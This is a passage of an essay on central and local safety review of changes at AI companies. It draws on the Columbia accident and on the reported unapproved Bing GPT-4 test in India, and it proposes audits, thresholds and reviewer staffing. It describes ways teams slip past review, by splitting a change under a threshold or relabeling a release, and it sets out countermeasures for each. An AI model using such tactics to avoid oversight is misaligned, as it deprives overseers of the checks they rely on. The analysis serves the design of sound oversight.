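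The accident also shows how a central body can fail. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team, which studied the foam strike during the flight, had the right expertise and asked for pictures of the wing, but managers turned them down. The team's first briefing took 40 minutes, but its findings reached the senior managers running the mission as a three-minute agenda item. Emails in which other engineers described their worries never reached those managers. The senior managers had the authority to act but very little time for each problem, and the engineers who understood this one could not get more of it.

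The Columbia board was mainly concerned with who sets limits and who may grant exceptions to them, and it did not argue for moving every decision to the top. It praised organizations that can work centrally or locally as the situation requires. In the Navy's reactor program, crews run the reactors day to day within limits that an independent office sets. The board's view is compatible with DORA's findings, which concern approval of routine changes.

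NASA created an independent authority in its chief engineer's office, and a task group that checked its progress was satisfied, according to SpaceRef. But an earlier reform had fallen short. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA set up the office without that authority and left most safety staff dependent on the programs for money. A government review criticized this funding arrangement in 1990, but it was still in place when *Columbia* launched.

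### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a central body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review their most capable models. According to Microsoft, the companies set up its procedures in 2021, and a model that passed certain capability thresholds needed review before its first release or its use in another product.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, reportedly without the board's approval. The claim became public in a 2024 *New York Times* article, reprinted by the NZ Herald. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some colleagues believed the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that the safety board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft's spokesman denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

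After an investigation by *The New Yorker* in April 2026, Microsoft changed its answer and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. According to the magazine's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, OpenAI director Tasha McCauley found out when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

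There had been public signs of trouble. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have had disturbing conversations with the new Bing chatbot months before its public launch. In February 2023 the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him, and the companies had to reassure the public.

If these accounts are right, central review failed twice. First, the safety board did not examine the test beforehand, because a central body sees only what somebody submits to it. Rules about releases can also easily leave out limited tests, whether or not that happened here. Second, the board heard about the strange behavior and didn't act. The board was hardly independent, since it belonged to the two companies that wanted to launch the product.

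People can also misreport what a central reviewer approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. If the directors had been able to look up the safety board's decisions, they would not have had to rely on anyone's summary.

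### Mixed arrangements

Most organizations combine the two kinds of review. The common combinations differ in what they cost and how they go wrong.

Setting rules centrally and having teams do their own checks needs the fewest central staff. In the ten-team example, the central body might need one person to write the rules and answer questions, while the teams do all 120 hours of review. The weakness is that each team interprets the rules for itself, under deadline pressure. NASA worked this way before *Columbia*, and its safety programs ended up with no common structure. The arrangement is sounder if teams occasionally have to show an outsider that their work meets the rules, as when Anthropic made the owners of faulty training environments fix them and have them recertified.

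Central review above a risk threshold uses the experts' time better. If 15% of changes count as high-risk, the three central reviewers receive 18 a week and can spend up to five hours on each, while the teams handle the other 102. The drawback is that somebody has to sort the changes, and if they mistake a high-risk change for a low-risk one, nobody outside the team reviews it. Small changes can do great damage. For example, the length limits that made Claude worse at coding were an instruction of a few words, which most people would not have sent for central review.

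Random central audits can check both the sorting and the local reviews. Auditing 10% of local approvals would take about 10 hours a week. This would give auditors a 10% chance of examining a single bad approval and an 88% chance of examining at least one of 20 bad approvals. Audits will therefore probably catch a team that has become careless but miss a single disastrous change. They also usually happen after the release. They fail if a team faces no consequences for bad approvals, because local reviewers soon learn that the audits don't matter.

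A company can also place reviewers inside the teams but have them report to someone outside the team, who decides their pay and promotion. These reviewers know the work and don't depend on the team's manager. This is the most expensive option because a reviewer with 30 hours can cover only two teams at 12 hours each, so the company needs five reviewers instead of three.

An embedded reviewer's independence also tends to fade. A reviewer who has lunch with the team every day will find it harder to block a launch that everyone has worked on for months. The Columbia board worried about this at the Kennedy Space Center, where quality inspectors worked inside the department they inspected and might become too "familiar" with it. Moving reviewers to new teams every year or so would help, but some of the local knowledge that justified embedding them would be lost. The team should not pay for its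 reviewer, whoever the reviewer reports to.

All of these reviewers still work for the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outside auditors should examine AI companies as a whole, including internal deployments and how the companies make safety decisions, because checking one model or system alone can give a false picture. They add that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so they want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Automatic monitoring would cover what changes fastest. Auditors would also carry out reviews after major releases or incidents, and occasionally study slower-changing matters, such as safety culture, in depth. The same schedule would suit a company's own central review body.

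### Staying under the threshold

Any threshold for central review gives teams a reason to stay below it. Suppose a company requires central review for a change that moves an important test score by more than 5 points. A team with a change worth 8 points can release it as two changes of 4, and neither gets central review. The team may not be trying to avoid review. DORA recommends small releases, for good reasons, and a team that follows this advice will cross the threshold less often.

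The remedy is to compare each change with the last version the central body reviewed, not with the previous release. The second change then brings the total to 8 points and triggers a review. This also catches slow drift from small changes by several teams. The comparison requires a record of what the central body last approved, which a good model registry would contain.

Relabeling a release as an experiment, a preview or a bug fix is harder to catch, because the change never gets a score. NASA managers similarly came to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue over 22 years. NASA's problem database included only strikes that somebody had officially declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", so a search would have shown far fewer strikes than had occurred. The Columbia board wanted the independent authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, so that the program could no longer hide a problem by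 renaming it.

An AI company can base a change's risk level on what the change touches instead of what its author calls it. Software can detect when a release alters weights, a system prompt or an agent's access, and assign the level. Authors could ask for a lower level, but someone outside the team would have to agree and write down why. Auditors should also look more closely at changes that score just below the threshold for review. If the threshold is 5 points, and 40 changes in a quarter score between 4 and 5 while only 6 score between 5 and 6, teams are probably adjusting their work to avoid review.

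### How three central reviewers could spend their time

The evidence favors local review for routine changes, with a small independent body for the work that teams can't do for themselves. In the ten-team example, the central reviewers' 90 hours might go as follows:

| Central task | Amount per week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review high-risk changes | 18, at 2 hours each | 36 |
| Audit local approvals at random | 10, at 1 hour each | 10 |
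| Compare changes from different teams that affect the same thing | About 200 pairs, at 5 minutes each | 17 |
| Total | | 63 |

The reviewers are busy 70% of the time, which leaves room for urgent cases and for talking to the teams. The third task deals with the combinations that local reviewers miss. Its time estimate depends on software being able to pick out the roughly 3% of cross-team pairs that affect the same prompt, setting or weights. If 10% of cross-team pairs did, comparing them would take 54 hours and bring the total to 100 hours, more than the reviewers have. Changes to an AI model overlap a great deal, so a company should measure this share before deciding how many central reviewers to hire.

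The central body would also need control over releases, to prevent a repeat of what reportedly happened in India. The systems that put models into use could block any high-risk change the body hasn't approved, including a test in one country. Teams will want a way around this for emergencies, but they tend to use emergency routes for changes that are merely late. DORA advises making the regular process fast enough for emergencies too, which is realistic only while the central reviewers have spare time.
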